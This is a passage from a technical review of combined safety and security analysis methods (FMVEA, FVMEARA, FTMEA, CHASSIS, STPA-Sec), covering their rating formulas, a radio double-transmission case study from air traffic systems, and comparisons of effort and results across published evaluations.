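Row 3 has the lowest severity because stolen login details do no immediate damage. But Schmittner and colleagues point out that stolen details enable further attacks. Someone who uses them to log in to the measurement device might be able to change its configuration, which could lead to the catastrophe in row 4, but neither row describes this sequence.

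This weakness comes from FMEA, which examines one cause at a time. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that FMVEA can therefore miss multi-stage attacks, especially when the attacker must get through several systems to reach the target. They suggest supporting it with a combination of attack trees and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A simpler partial remedy, which is not in the paper, would be an extra column listing what each attack makes possible next. Row 3 would then point to row 4, and the team could reconsider the label "insignificant".

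FMVEA also covers only human attackers. It excludes viruses and other malicious programs that act on their own, because motivation and capabilities do not describe them well. A program that spreads by itself may reach a plant that nobody intended to attack. The paper mentions Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged industrial equipment, as a reason for analysing safety and security together. FMVEA could rate the people who released such a worm, but it has no ratings for what the worm does afterwards.

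Schmittner and colleagues recommend FMVEA for qualitative, high-level analysis early in design. They also expect security measures to need updating more often than safety measures, because attack methods change and knowledge about the protections spreads.

### FVMEARA rates the weakness and leaves out the attacker

Chemali, Conrard and Bayart presented a variant called FVMEARA in 2020. Chemali's 2021 doctoral thesis on industrial control systems, *Méthodologie orientée sûreté de fonctionnement pour la cybersécurité des systèmes de contrôle-commande*, describes what appears to be the same method under a French name. The method keeps Schmittner's chain but not the attack score. Chemali considers the likelihood of a cyberattack impractical to estimate and sometimes meaningless, so he assumes all attackers are similarly motivated to do as much damage as possible.

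A vulnerability score from 0 to 10 replaces attack probability. It depends on how an attacker can reach the weakness, how complicated the attack is and how often the attacker has to log in, and it is adjusted for factors such as whether a fix exists. Chemali also adapts STRIDE to control systems by splitting tampering into three threat modes, based on whether the attacker falsifies data for the actuators, the sensors or the supervision system.

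The thesis rates severity with a formula.

severity = (safety impact + security impact + financial impact) × (1 − D) × (1 − SS) × SZ × TD

D measures how well the system detects the threat, and SS measures how far a safety system covers it. SZ is higher in dangerous zones, and TD reflects the share of systems affected. A result from 1,001 to 9,999 is critical, and a result of 10,000 or more is catastrophic.

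Chemali's example is a group of mobile robots that get their orders through a wireless router. An attacker floods the router, and a robot may then collide with a person. The safety impact is 1,000, the score for injuries that the person will probably survive. The complete loss of availability adds 3,750, and the financial damage adds 10. The other factors are all 1 at this stage, so the severity is the sum of these scores, 4,760, which is rated critical. The vulnerability score is 6.8, which is rated medium, and the combination of the two is rated unacceptable.

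To reduce the risk, Chemali first adds a second router with different hardware and a different operating system, along with a system that detects intrusions and switches between the two routers. The availability impact falls to 0 and D rises to 0.66, so the severity becomes (1,000 + 10) × 0.34 = 343.4. That severity is medium, but the risk is still too high. Encryption and stronger authentication then reduce the vulnerability score to 3, which makes the risk acceptable.

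The procedure makes it easy to see which measure changed which number, but the numbers are harder to defend. In the first calculation, the failed router counts almost four times as much as the injured person, although the injury is what makes the router's failure a safety problem. The safety impact of 1,000 is also the bottom of a range that goes up to 10,000. Using the top of the range would have raised the severity to 13,760 and changed the attack's rating from critical to catastrophic.

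Chemali uses two risk matrices, so nobody has to decide which vulnerability score is equivalent to which failure rate. The safety matrix combines severity with the probability of a failure, and the security matrix combines severity with the vulnerability score. A separate step near the end reconciles the safety and security results.

### FTMEA gives safety credit for security measures

FMVEA's inventors tried it in 2014 on vehicles that communicate with one another, and in 2024 Binder and colleagues applied it to smart functions for an existing campervan. In *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026) list the campervan study in a survey of existing methods. They criticise FMVEA and FMVEARA for relying on qualitative mapping or expert judgement to determine how failures and attacks affect each other.

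FTMEA, a method from Armato and colleagues at Bosch, is meant for the chips used in cars. Its first table pairs failure modes with threat modes that lead to the same effect. Each pair gets a correlation factor from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A second table covers countermeasures, whose factors run from −1 to 1 because a security measure can help or hinder safety, and vice versa. A lock that keeps attackers from overwriting a setting also prevents accidental overwriting, so its factor is positive, while encryption that hides data from a safety monitor would have a negative factor.

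These factors then correct the occurrence and detection ratings in the risk priority number, the traditional FMEA product of severity, occurrence and detection. The corrected detection rating is

corrected D = D − D × ΣC

where ΣC is the sum of the factors for the measures that affect detection. Fractions are rounded down, and the result always stays between 1 and 10. The occurrence rating has the same kind of correction for preventive measures.

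Suppose a failure has a detection rating of 8, which means the existing checks would probably miss it. Two security measures also help to detect it, with factors of 0.5 and 0.25. The factors add up to 0.75, so the corrected rating is 8 − 8 × 0.75 = 2. If severity is 9 and occurrence is 3, the risk priority number falls from 216 to 54. If there were instead a single measure with a factor of −0.5, the rating would rise to 12 and be capped at 10.

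Adding the factors assumes that the measures never catch the same failures. If one measure detects half of the failures and the other independently detects a quarter, together they miss three eighths, not a quarter, and the rating of 8 would fall to 3 instead of 2. The error grows with the factors. Two measures with factors of 0.5 reduce any detection rating to 1, the best possible, even if both catch the same half of the failures. Rounding down makes the ratings still more optimistic, since even a factor of 0.01 turns a 7 into a 6.

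Armato and colleagues want to derive the factors from the structure of the circuit. For a common effect, they trace all the logic that can influence the affected output and check how much of it an attacker could also control. A larger overlap gives a higher factor. For countermeasures, they calculate how much harder it is to set a part of the circuit to a chosen value from outside, or how much of the circuit two alarms both observe.

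Armato and colleagues present one case study, of a configuration register, which is a small memory on a chip in a car's sensor module. It holds calibration values, and a wrong value can distort the sensor data and cause the car to brake by mistake. The safety measure is a parity check, which detects some accidental changes. The security measure is a lock that blocks writes to the register. They find that the lock fully covers unintended writes and partly covers faults in the logic that handles writing, which lowers the risk priority numbers of both failures.

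The case is a good example of a security measure that also improves safety, and of a correction that engineers can trace to particular parts of a circuit. It is weaker evidence that the correction factors are accurate. The paper's abstract describes the factors as validated with data from deliberately injected faults and attacks, but its conclusion says that they come from structural analysis and leaves the comparison with dynamic simulation to future work. Both highlighted corrections lower the risk, and the paper suggests that such reductions let a team save effort and leave out additional measures. If a factor is too high, the team may leave out a measure that it needed. The case covers a single register, so it cannot show how often that would happen on a whole chip, where many measures interact.

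### Adding and multiplying ratings

FMVEA's risk number and FTMEA's risk priority number are both calculated by multiplying ratings on ordinal scales. These scales define an order but not the distances between ratings, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report that itself uses risk priority numbers, acknowledges that statements such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity and that averaging several raters' scores is not justified. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) calls the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

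Each step on a frequency scale commonly stands for a tenfold increase. If the same is true of the severity scale, a scenario with a severity of 1 and a frequency of 6 carries a hundred times the risk of one with a severity of 2 and a frequency of 3, even though multiplying the two ratings gives 6 in both cases. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) describes an example with typical values from standards in which scenarios with the same product differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

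Multiplying the ratings fails in this example, but adding them gives 7 and 5, and the difference of two steps correctly represents a factor of a hundred. Logarithms work the same way, which is the best mathematical argument for adding ratings as FMVEA does for attacks. The argument only holds if every step on every scale represents the same factor. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that in practice a step on a linear scale gets the same influence as a step on a logarithmic one, and concludes that there is no correct way to combine ratings on ordinal scales. For FMVEA, nobody has measured whether moving a system from a private to a public network multiplies successful attacks by the same factor as moving an attacker from low to medium capabilities.

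A more modest defence is that the total only needs to put attacks in a sensible order. If one attack rates higher than another on at least one of the four scales and lower on none, its total is higher no matter how unequal the steps are. This holds for 1,215 of the 3,240 possible pairs of the 81 rating combinations. In the other 2,025, the order or tie depends on treating all steps as equal.

The test stand has examples of both. For either attacker, the mobile connection scores higher than the internal one because its reachability is 3 instead of 2 and the other ratings are the same. That ranking holds as long as the ratings are right. The insider also scores higher than the hacker, but this ranking depends on how motivation and capability are weighted, because the insider has two steps more motivation and one step less capability. If a step in capability mattered three times as much as a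 step in motivation, the hacker would score higher.

The ratings are also useful even if nobody adds them up. If two engineers disagree about how likely an attack is, they can use the ratings to find out whether they disagree about the attacker's skill or about the network. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, had already proposed a way to rank failure modes from qualitative ratings without converting them to numbers.

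None of this makes attacks comparable with failures. Suppose the worn memory cell in the test stand causes one failure in ten million hours of operation. The attack in the neighbouring row has a score of 8, and there is no way to tell which is more likely. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not calibrated against failure probabilities, and they looked at decoy systems as a possible source of data. In an experiment by the security company Trend Micro, three imitation industrial systems recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, excluding automated ones. Schmittner and colleagues warn against treating such figures as valid for quantitative analysis. The count is also a poor guide to attacks on a plant that is not exposed to the internet.

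Armato and colleagues propose matching failure probabilities with the attack feasibility ratings of ISO/SAE 21434 in a single risk matrix. Every row then gets a comparable label, but somebody still has to decide which failure rate corresponds to which feasibility rating, and the paper has no attack data to support that choice. Until such data exist, a team can sort the shared table by severity and rank failures and attacks separately within each severity level. For the test stand, the worn memory cell and the intercepted configuration would both be at the top, the first with its failure rate and the second with its four ratings.

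## How CHASSIS derives requirements from misuse cases

CHASSIS (combined harm assessment of safety and security for information systems) produces a set of requirements, which state what a system must do or must not allow. Analysts start with the ways people use the system and work out how each use could go wrong, by accident or through an attack. Unlike teams using SAHARA or FMVEA, they do not rate each problem they find. Christian Raspotnig, Peter Karpati and Vikash Katta introduced the method in 2012, and Raspotnig, Katta and colleagues (2013) extended it in *Enhancing CHASSIS*.

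### Misuse cases

A use case describes, step by step, something a person does with a system, such as ordering goods from an online shop. Software teams write use cases to decide what to build. Use cases help less with security, because customers seldom state security requirements directly and worry instead about what should not happen. Sindre and Opdahl therefore proposed the opposite, the misuse case, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. They define it as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for an organisation or a particular stakeholder. The person who starts it is called a mis-actor.

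Misuse cases appear in the same diagram as ordinary use cases, but in inverted colours. Lines labelled "prevents" and "detects" run from protective functions, such as encrypting messages or monitoring the system, to the misuse cases they counter. A line labelled "includes" means that a misuse case relies on an ordinary function. For example, an attacker can flood an online shop just by using its normal features repeatedly.

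Most of the detail goes into a text template. Its fields include the misuser's steps, the misuser's likely skills and motives, the points where someone could prevent or detect the misuse, and the preconditions the misuse depends on. In Sindre and Opdahl's example, a crook obtains the shop operator's password. One precondition is that the operator can log on over the network. The shop could remove this precondition by allowing operators to log on only from a machine in its own building.

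Sindre and Opdahl suggest a rule of thumb for separating requirements from design: it is a requirement that a certain misuse must not happen, while how to prevent it is a design decision. They also point out that a feature that is cheap to build can still be expensive overall if it enables a dangerous misuse that is costly to protect against. A team that sees this early may drop the feature.

They wrote about security but noted that misuse cases could be extended to safety, since safety requirements also describe what should not happen. Their template already allows for accidental misuse. *Misuse Cases* suggests calling the safety version "failure cases", but CHASSIS uses "misuse case" for both.

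### Eight steps

Raspotnig, Karpati and Katta (2012) wrote a draft *CHASSIS guideline* for applying the method. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) divides the method into eight steps in three stages. Analysts describe the intended use in the first stage, look for harm in the second, and turn the findings into requirements in the third.

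| Stage | Step | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | Descriptions of the system's operation and surroundings | Use cases, as diagrams and as text, and sequence diagrams |
| 2 | 4 | Use cases and guidewords | Misuse case diagrams |
| 2 | 5 | Misuse case diagrams | Misuse cases as text |
| 2 | 6 | Misuse cases as text | Failure sequence diagrams and misuse sequence diagrams |
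| 3 | 7 | The misuse cases and their details | HAZOP tables |
| 3 | 8 | HAZOP tables | Safety and security requirements |

In step 4, the team combines each use case with guidewords, which are prompts such as "no" and "late" from the HAZOP technique. The team looks for accidents and attacks in separate sessions, using the same guidewords for both.

A sequence diagram has a vertical line for each person or component, with time running down the page and arrows for the messages between them. A failure sequence diagram marks in red where something breaks and how the effects spread. A misuse sequence diagram does the same for an attacker's actions. Unlike misuse case diagrams, these diagrams show timing, which makes them useful for analysing harm that depends on the order of events. Torkildson and colleagues consider this the method's particular strength. In one hazard they found with CHASSIS,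 an operator gives a boat commands before completing the safety and security procedures, and delays in the boat's components make the commands take effect too late.

### Two people transmit at once

In *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*, Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl (2018) tried CHASSIS with two small-to-medium-sized suppliers of air traffic systems, one of which makes radio systems for air traffic controllers. In the article's addendum, readers can follow one of that supplier's use cases, "transmit radio message", through most of the steps.

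1. The controller presses the transmit button.
2. The radio client turns the controller's voice into data packets and sets the frequency.
3. The radio server receives the packets and passes them to the correct radio.
4. The radio converts them into an AM signal and sends it to the antenna.

The text version has two preconditions, that the frequency is correct and that the channel is free.

For the safety analysis, the participants first tried the guideword "late" with "transmit". They discussed whether their system could delay a message, then switched to "no", which fitted the misuse case "communication failure" better. When the researchers asked for more failures, one participant suggested "double transmission", in which the controller and a flight crew press their buttons at the same time on a channel that carries only one message at a time. Each believes the channel is free and doesn't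 notice the other talking. A third misuse case, "interference", came from applying "no" to receiving a message.

The group chose double transmission for closer study and drew a failure sequence diagram of it. While discussing the diagram, the participants worked out how someone could notice the problem, and the researchers recorded three mitigation points in the text template.

- Another flight crew hears the overlap and tells the controller or the first crew. This works because aviation radio uses AM, and two overlapping AM signals produce an audible tone.
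- The receiver recognises the overlap and informs the voice communication system. This works only if the two transmissions start at least some milliseconds apart.
- A procedure tells people to transmit again after a certain time.

The entry in the HAZOP table then puts the radio problem in the context of air traffic.

| Column | Entry for double transmission |
|---|---|
| Item | Voice communication system |
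| Parameter | Safety-related messages from controller to flight crew |
| Guideword | No |
| Cause | Both start transmitting at the same time on the same channel |
| Consequence | The crew misses an instruction, the controller does not know, and the crew does not act in time |
| Hazard | Two aircraft on a collision course, or one flying towards an obstacle |
| Recommendation | The three mitigation points |

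The addendum does not include a written requirement. An illustrative safety requirement that follows Sindre and Opdahl's rule of thumb could be: "Whenever a controller's message overlaps with another transmission, the controller must learn of it within two seconds." The designers can then choose to meet it with a detector in the receiver or in some other way. The participants also noted that a detector could cause false alarms, so it needs its own safety analysis.

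### An attacker transmits on purpose

For the security analysis, the group applied the guideword "other" to the same use cases and found three misuse cases: an attacker pretends to be the controller, regularly causes double transmissions, or blocks normal communication. The group then considered how each would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The second of these misuse cases is the earlier accident, repeated deliberately. The participants had carried the idea over from the safety analysis, where they had just learned how much harm an unnoticed overlap could do. They made one misuse case diagram for safety and another for security. A single diagram, sketched here as an illustration, would have these connections:

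| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and flight crew, by accident | start | Double transmission |
| Attacker | starts | Repeated double transmission |
| Both misuse cases | threaten | "Transmit radio message" and "receive radio message" |
| Detection of overlapping transmissions | detects | Both misuse cases |

The detector serves both safety and security, but it does not adequately counter the attack alone, and neither do the other mitigation points. Transmitting again solves the problem when two transmissions overlap by chance, but an attacker can also transmit over the second attempt. Two people rarely press their buttons within a few milliseconds of each other, but an attacker with access to the controller's equipment might be able to match the controller's timing that closely every time and escape detection.

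A security requirement could therefore be, for example, that someone who transmits over a controller's messages must not be able to keep the controller from reaching an aircraft for more than 30 seconds. The detector would help to meet this requirement by revealing the attack, but the controller would also need another way to reach the aircraft, such as a second frequency.

The group drew its misuse sequence diagram for the attacker who pretends to be the controller. The participants worked out how an outsider could give a flight crew instructions without the real controller noticing or regaining control, and then how the controller might detect the deception. They again proposed detecting overlaps. This would detect an impostor who talked at the same time as somebody else, but not one who waited for silence.

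Torkildson and colleagues list four possible relationships between safety and security requirements. One can depend on the other, they can reinforce each other, they can conflict, or they can be independent. The overlap detector is a case of reinforcement. A conflict would arise if the team also required the system to mute any station that keeps causing overlaps, because that would silence some attackers but also a pilot whose transmit button is stuck.

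Such connections are easy to lose in a long list of requirements. Katta, Raspotnig and colleagues (2013), in *Requirements Management in a Combined Process for Safety and Security Assessments*, added SaTrAp, a way to record them. It defines which documents and diagrams a project produces and which links between them the team should record, and it comes with a prototype tool. In the radio example, an engineer who wanted to replace the detector with a cheaper one could see that both a safety and a security requirement depend on it. Katta and colleagues tried SaTrAp on a remote tower, from which controllers direct traffic at an airport elsewhere. *Investigating fulfilment of traceability requirements in a combined process* (2015) uses the same example.

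### Five engineers at two companies

The 2018 evaluation was the first test of CHASSIS in industrial case studies. The radio supplier's two participants were engineers with 25 and 15 years in the IT industry. They had experience in safety assessment but had never used HAZOP in practice. The other company supplies systems that control airport lights, and its three participants had 22, 20 and 10 years in the industry. All five knew more about safety than about security.

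The second group studied how a controller adjusts the runway lights. Using the guidewords "no" and "late", it found that the lights might not adjust or might adjust too late. For security, it considered an insider who takes control of the lights at a substation on the airfield or through the airport's computer network.

The researchers prepared the use cases and sequence diagrams in advance and led much of the discussion. Time was short, so both groups skipped some steps. The table gives the approximate number of minutes for each part.

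| Part | Radio, safety | Radio, security | Lights, safety | Lights, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse case diagrams | 17 | 23 | 26 | under 10 |
| Misuse case as text | 27 | skipped | skipped | skipped |
| Failure or misuse sequence diagrams | 12 | 10 | 33 | 19 |
| Whole assessment | 64 | 35 | 66 | 34 |

The participants found the sequence diagrams easy to read. The airport lights engineers immediately noticed that the researchers had included servers that were not part of their configuration, and they corrected each other's understanding of the system. One called the failure sequence diagram "a very good way to discuss". Both groups also readily began to think like an attacker.

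Drawing the diagrams was harder. One radio engineer did not know that time runs down the page or think to mark the failure in red. The other group was unsure which colour to use for the last arrow in an attack, from the lights to the flight crew, because the lights were behaving as the system allows but the result was dangerous. The guideword "other" was also ambiguous when applied to "adjustment of runway lights", since it could mean another kind of adjustment, the adjustment of other lights, or something else.

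Because the text versions were skipped, much of the information the participants mentioned went unrecorded, such as weather conditions, assumptions about what controllers would do and the equipment an attacker would need. The template has fields for these details, but the diagrams have hardly any room for them.

Four of the five participants later filled in a questionnaire with 24 statements. They agreed most strongly that CHASSIS helped discussion and common understanding. They also found it easy to learn and efficient to work with, and would consider using it again. In the open questions, the radio engineers worried that diagrams of complicated systems might become too complex. One of the airport lights engineers doubted that CHASSIS caught risks better than an ordinary FMEA, and saw nothing in it to ensure that a team finds every risk. He also warned that it could take too much time unless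 companies merged it with analyses they already do.

Raspotnig and colleagues conclude that CHASSIS is easy to use and that handling safety and security together helps because a team can reuse techniques, information and knowledge. The sessions support the claim about reuse. For example, the radio engineers used an accident they had already analysed as the basis for an attack scenario.

It is less clear that reuse saves time. Security took about half as long as safety in both companies, but the radio group had skipped the text version for security. The diagrams alone took that group 29 minutes for safety and 33 for security. The airport lights group did get faster on the same parts, from 59 minutes for safety to less than 30 for security. However, both groups did safety first, so practice with the diagrams could explain the improvement just as well as the reuse of knowledge. A fairer test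 would have some groups start with security and others analyse the two separately.

The evaluation has other limits. The method's inventors ran the sessions and judged the results, and nobody checked which hazards or threats the groups had missed. The times leave out the researchers' preparation, which a company would have to do itself. The addendum also has no example of the last step, writing requirements. A test with five people can't establish how well the method works in general, though it does show that engineers can learn the diagrams in an afternoon and have useful discussions with them. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis about one software team, also found misuse cases easy to learn and use, which makes that part of the result more credible.

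The radio session took place in March 2012, before the draft guideline came out that November. But in 2018, Raspotnig and colleagues still wrote that the method needed better documentation, including more detailed guidance on the process.

### Choosing what matters without a rating

CHASSIS has no procedure for deciding which misuse cases are most important. Sindre and Opdahl had left this to later work. They suggested weighing the likelihood of a misuse and the resulting loss against the cost of preventing it, but did not say how to estimate either.

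The radio engineers still had to choose a misuse case. One argued that double transmission was the most critical because it would be harder to detect and mitigate. The other replied that several other communication failures could also go unnoticed. They agreed to continue with double transmission, though they had no common scale for comparing it with the alternatives. In the security analysis, one of them set aside an insider attack, arguing that nobody would have the necessary knowledge and means. SAHARA would have made that judgement explicit as separate ratings for know-how and resources.

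The HAZOP table had a column for risk, but the group never used it, and the researchers removed it from the published version. A team could fill this column with ratings from another method. For an attack, SAHARA's ratings for know-how and resources would take little extra work, because the misuser profile in the text template already covers much of what they require. The airport lights engineer who doubted the method's completeness made a similar suggestion, which was to list all risks and then analyse only those that would have an impact.

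### Experts in the same room

Cioroaica and colleagues describe the search for misuse cases as a brainstorming session for safety experts, security experts and domain experts. They can discuss the diagrams together even if they have different training.

The airport lights group is a small example of the benefit. One participant mostly explained how the lighting system could fail internally. Another, who knew more about how controllers and flight crews work, pointed out that the most critical part of a landing is the last ten seconds before touchdown. An attacker would have good reason to wait for those ten seconds, but an engineer who knew only the lighting network might have treated a loss of the lights as equally serious at any time.

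However, no experienced security specialist, no controller and no pilot took part in the evaluation. The airport lights engineers thought the failure sequence diagram would be a good basis for discussions with controllers and flight crews.

Because CHASSIS relies on experts, different groups may find different misuse cases. Raspotnig and colleagues suggest listing every combination of guideword and use case phrase, possibly by computer. The team would then not have to think of each combination, but somebody who knows the airport would still have to recognise which ones are dangerous.

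## What comparisons of the methods have measured

Four studies have applied at least one of the three methods and a competing method to the same system. One recorded how many hours each method took, and another counted the requirements each method produced. The other two report the analysts' judgements. In two of the four studies, the researchers had helped invent one of the methods they compared.

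### A car system and a model boat

*A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS* (Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, 2015) was the earliest comparison, published a year after FMVEA by a group that included FMVEA's inventors. It applied both methods to a car system in which computers control physical parts, and compared six qualities, including how well each suits risk rating and how comparable the results of repeated analyses would be. According to Torkildson and colleagues, who summarise some of the findings, FMVEA needs at least a list of the system's elements and their connections to give meaningful results. CHASSIS can start from less and can also cover risks that do not arise directly from the system model.

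In 2018, Torkildson and colleagues used the same six criteria and added STPA-Sec to the comparison. STPA-Sec extends the safety method STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) to cover attacks. STPA treats a system as a set of controllers, which can be computers or people, that give commands. For each command, the analysis team asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, or to give it too early or too late.

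Their test system was Revolt, a 1:20 model of a concept ship, three metres long and weighing 257 kilograms. At the time people still steered it remotely, because it lacked the sensors to track other objects. The researchers did the analyses themselves, first with FMVEA, then with STPA and STPA-Sec, and finally with CHASSIS. Each method covered a different part of the problem:

- FMVEA covered one component, the boat's embedded computer.
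- STPA-Sec covered four control actions: controlling the boat's position, speed and course, and controlling access to its systems.
- CHASSIS covered one use case, in which an operator runs and monitors the boat from a distance.

### Recounting the hours

Torkildson and colleagues list the hours for each activity. The table below groups the activities by purpose, which the original does not.

| Hours spent on | FMVEA | STPA-Sec | CHASSIS |
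|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, such as describing the system | 18 | 42 | 13 |
| Finding hazards and threats | 27 | 40 | 54.5 |
| Rating risks | 10 | none listed | none listed |
| Working out mitigations | 23 | none listed | 15 |
| Total | 78 | 82 | 82.5 |
| Total without rating and mitigation | 45 | 82 | 67.5 |

The totals are within 6 percent of each other. Yet Cioroaica and colleagues, citing the same study three years later, write that STPA-Sec took almost twice as much effort as FMVEA, and that CHASSIS took roughly 50 percent more than FMVEA. They do not explain the calculation, but they probably left out the hours for rating and mitigation. In the bottom row of the table, the 82 hours for STPA-Sec are 1.8 times the 45 for FMVEA, and the 67.5 for CHASSIS are 1.5 times.

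Leaving those hours out makes sense for someone who only wants to know how long it takes to find problems. A company that also wants rated risks and countermeasures has to spend the other 33 hours on FMVEA, and would need more hours for STPA-Sec, which were not recorded. For CHASSIS, the time spent finding problems can't be fully separated from the time spent on countermeasures, because its HAZOP table, which took 20.5 hours, has a column for recommendations.

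Torkildson and colleagues conclude only that STPA-Sec and CHASSIS can take longer than FMVEA. They attribute this to both methods having more activities and each activity taking more effort, but each reason holds for only one of the methods. STPA-Sec had fewer activities than FMVEA (five against six), but they took longer, averaging 16.4 hours against 13. CHASSIS had more activities than FMVEA (eight), but they took less time, at about 10 hours each.

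The order of the analyses is a bigger problem. By the time the researchers started on CHASSIS, they had spent 160 hours studying the boat. Some of the FMVEA hours probably went into learning things they could reuse in the later analyses, which would make FMVEA look slower than it is and the other two methods look faster.

### Which hazards each method found

The methods led the researchers to different kinds of problem.

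| Method | Kind of problem | Example of an accident | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | A fault or attack in a single component | The communication link fails | Someone jams the wireless connection |
| STPA-Sec | Interactions between components or people | An operator sets a route although the dock has not permitted it, because other ships are leaving | Jamming delays a speed command from the shore |
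| CHASSIS | The sequence of operations | An operator gives commands before completing the safety procedures, and delays make them take effect too late | Someone uses a weakness in the communication system to change system files |

These differences follow from where each method starts. A team that works through a list of parts will think of broken and jammed parts, but has no particular reason to think about the other ships at the dock. The jammed connection appears under both FMVEA and STPA-Sec, but only the STPA-Sec entry links it to a command that the boat must receive in time.

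Torkildson and colleagues warn that STPA-Sec can miss weaknesses that do not affect a control action, such as poor encryption of stored data. FMVEA covers these through the "information disclosure" category in STRIDE.

The claim that STPA-Sec and CHASSIS also find more hazards than FMVEA is weaker. The study gives no count for any method, and the order of the analyses matters here too, because people who have already studied a boat for weeks should find more hazards. The researchers concede that their lists may be incomplete but expect other analysts to find the same main differences between the methods. That seems likely for differences in the kinds of hazard found. They suggest using STPA-Sec or CHASSIS to find hazards and FMVEA to rate some of them, though they consider none of the three sufficient for a boat that learns.

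*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, a follow-up by the same team, provides direct evidence that the order of the analyses affects results. The team again analysed an autonomous boat and found more safety risks when they did the security analysis before the safety analysis than when they did it after. SAHARA starts with safety, and so did both industrial trials of CHASSIS. It is an open question whether reversing the order would help there too.

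### A platoon of vehicles

Of the four groups, only Cioroaica and colleagues included SAHARA. In 2021 they applied all three methods and STPA-Sec to a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together at the same speed to save fuel. A roadside unit sends a speed limit to the leading vehicle, which passes it on to the others by radio. They published their results as grades and did not list the hazards or threats that each method found.

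| | SAHARA | FMVEA | CHASSIS | STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the input | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Effort | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Repeatability | High | High | Low | Low |
| Needs domain expertise | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encourages creative analysis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The group did not measure effort. It cites the boat study for support, but that study did not include SAHARA, so SAHARA's "medium" rating is not based on recorded hours. Cioroaica and colleagues also say that STPA-Sec and CHASSIS both need a longer preparation phase than FMVEA. In the boat study, STPA-Sec did need longer than FMVEA, but CHASSIS needed less time, 13 hours compared with 18.

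The two groups disagree about which method a project can start earlier. Torkildson and colleagues favour CHASSIS because a young project may not have the list of components that FMVEA needs. Cioroaica and colleagues favour FMVEA because CHASSIS needs use cases and sequence diagrams. Both are right about the inputs, so the answer depends on which inputs a project has first. A supplier adapting an existing product starts with a parts list, while a team with a new idea for a service may have only a description of how people would use it.

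### Software updates for a fleet

In *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, Lee and Madnick (2021) compared CHASSIS with cybersafety, their own method, which builds on STPA. They applied both to a fleet of self-driving taxis that receives wireless software updates, and counted the resulting requirements.

| Requirements about | Cybersafety | CHASSIS |
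|---|---|---|
| Management | 7 | 2 |
| Organisation and operations | 14 | 7 |
| Vehicle design | 13 | 10 |
| The operator's computer infrastructure | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 23 |

Cybersafety produced more than twice as many requirements as CHASSIS, but 22 of the 25 extra ones concern matters outside the vehicle, and the two methods produced nearly the same number on vehicle design. Cybersafety analysts treat managers, software suppliers and the control centre as controllers from the start. They identified, for example, the danger of a fleet going into service before its operator has an agreement with the network provider. CHASSIS was not designed for relationships between organisations, though Lee and Madnick found that they could widen its use cases to include some of them.

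A count of requirements also depends on how the analysts divide them. The cybersafety list has one requirement to write plans for responding to an attack and another to practise them, which a different analyst could have combined. The total is also uncertain, because the same paper gives 48 in one passage and 44 in another.

CHASSIS also produced requirements that cybersafety had missed, for preventing human error from sending out a wrong or outdated update and for making critical features tamper-proof. It was better at layered defence too, which means having separate ways to prevent and detect an attack at each component that handles the information. Lee and Madnick therefore recommend using CHASSIS to supplement the last stage of their own method.

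Finally, they checked their results against a real case in which two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They concluded that the cybersafety recommendations would probably have reduced the risk, but drew no such conclusion about CHASSIS. The hack had been public for years, and people who already know about an attack are likely to recommend measures against it.

Later publications give opinions about the three methods but no new hours or counts. *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes the modelling workload of CHASSIS as potentially substantial. Adach, in *A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats*, considers that CHASSIS requires advanced expert knowledge and that FMVEA may overlook interactions between safety and security. By contrast, Lee and Madnick had thought that a team could use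 CHASSIS for a high-level analysis without knowing the system in depth.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) evaluates a newer set of tools for joint analysis through an expert survey and a workshop. The experts knew more about safety than security, as did all five engineers in the industrial trials of CHASSIS. The researchers acknowledge that the experts may therefore have missed key security problems, and that the results do not generalise.

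### What a fairer comparison would look like

Using a separate team for each method would remove the problem of order. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (2021) compares two other co-analysis methods on a conceptual autonomous ship. A different team applied each method, so that nobody carried ideas from one analysis into the other. But with only one team per method, a difference in the results may come from the people rather than the method, and it takes several teams per method to tell which.

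*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a larger test of older techniques, in which participants looked for software safety requirements with FMEA, STPA or fault trees. Those who used STPA were on average 12 percent more effective than those who used FMEA, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021), but they took 22 minutes longer. Participants did not find either technique significantly easier to use or understand.

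This result agrees with the impression from the boat study that a control-based method finds more and takes longer. It is only indirect evidence about FMVEA, because the participants were not looking for attacks.

### Would a second team get the same result?

A hazard analysis method is repeatable if different analysts who apply it to the same system get the same results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) gives this definition and a test for it, in which several analysts work independently and then compare their findings. Such a test was outside the paper's scope, and none of the four comparisons above includes one.

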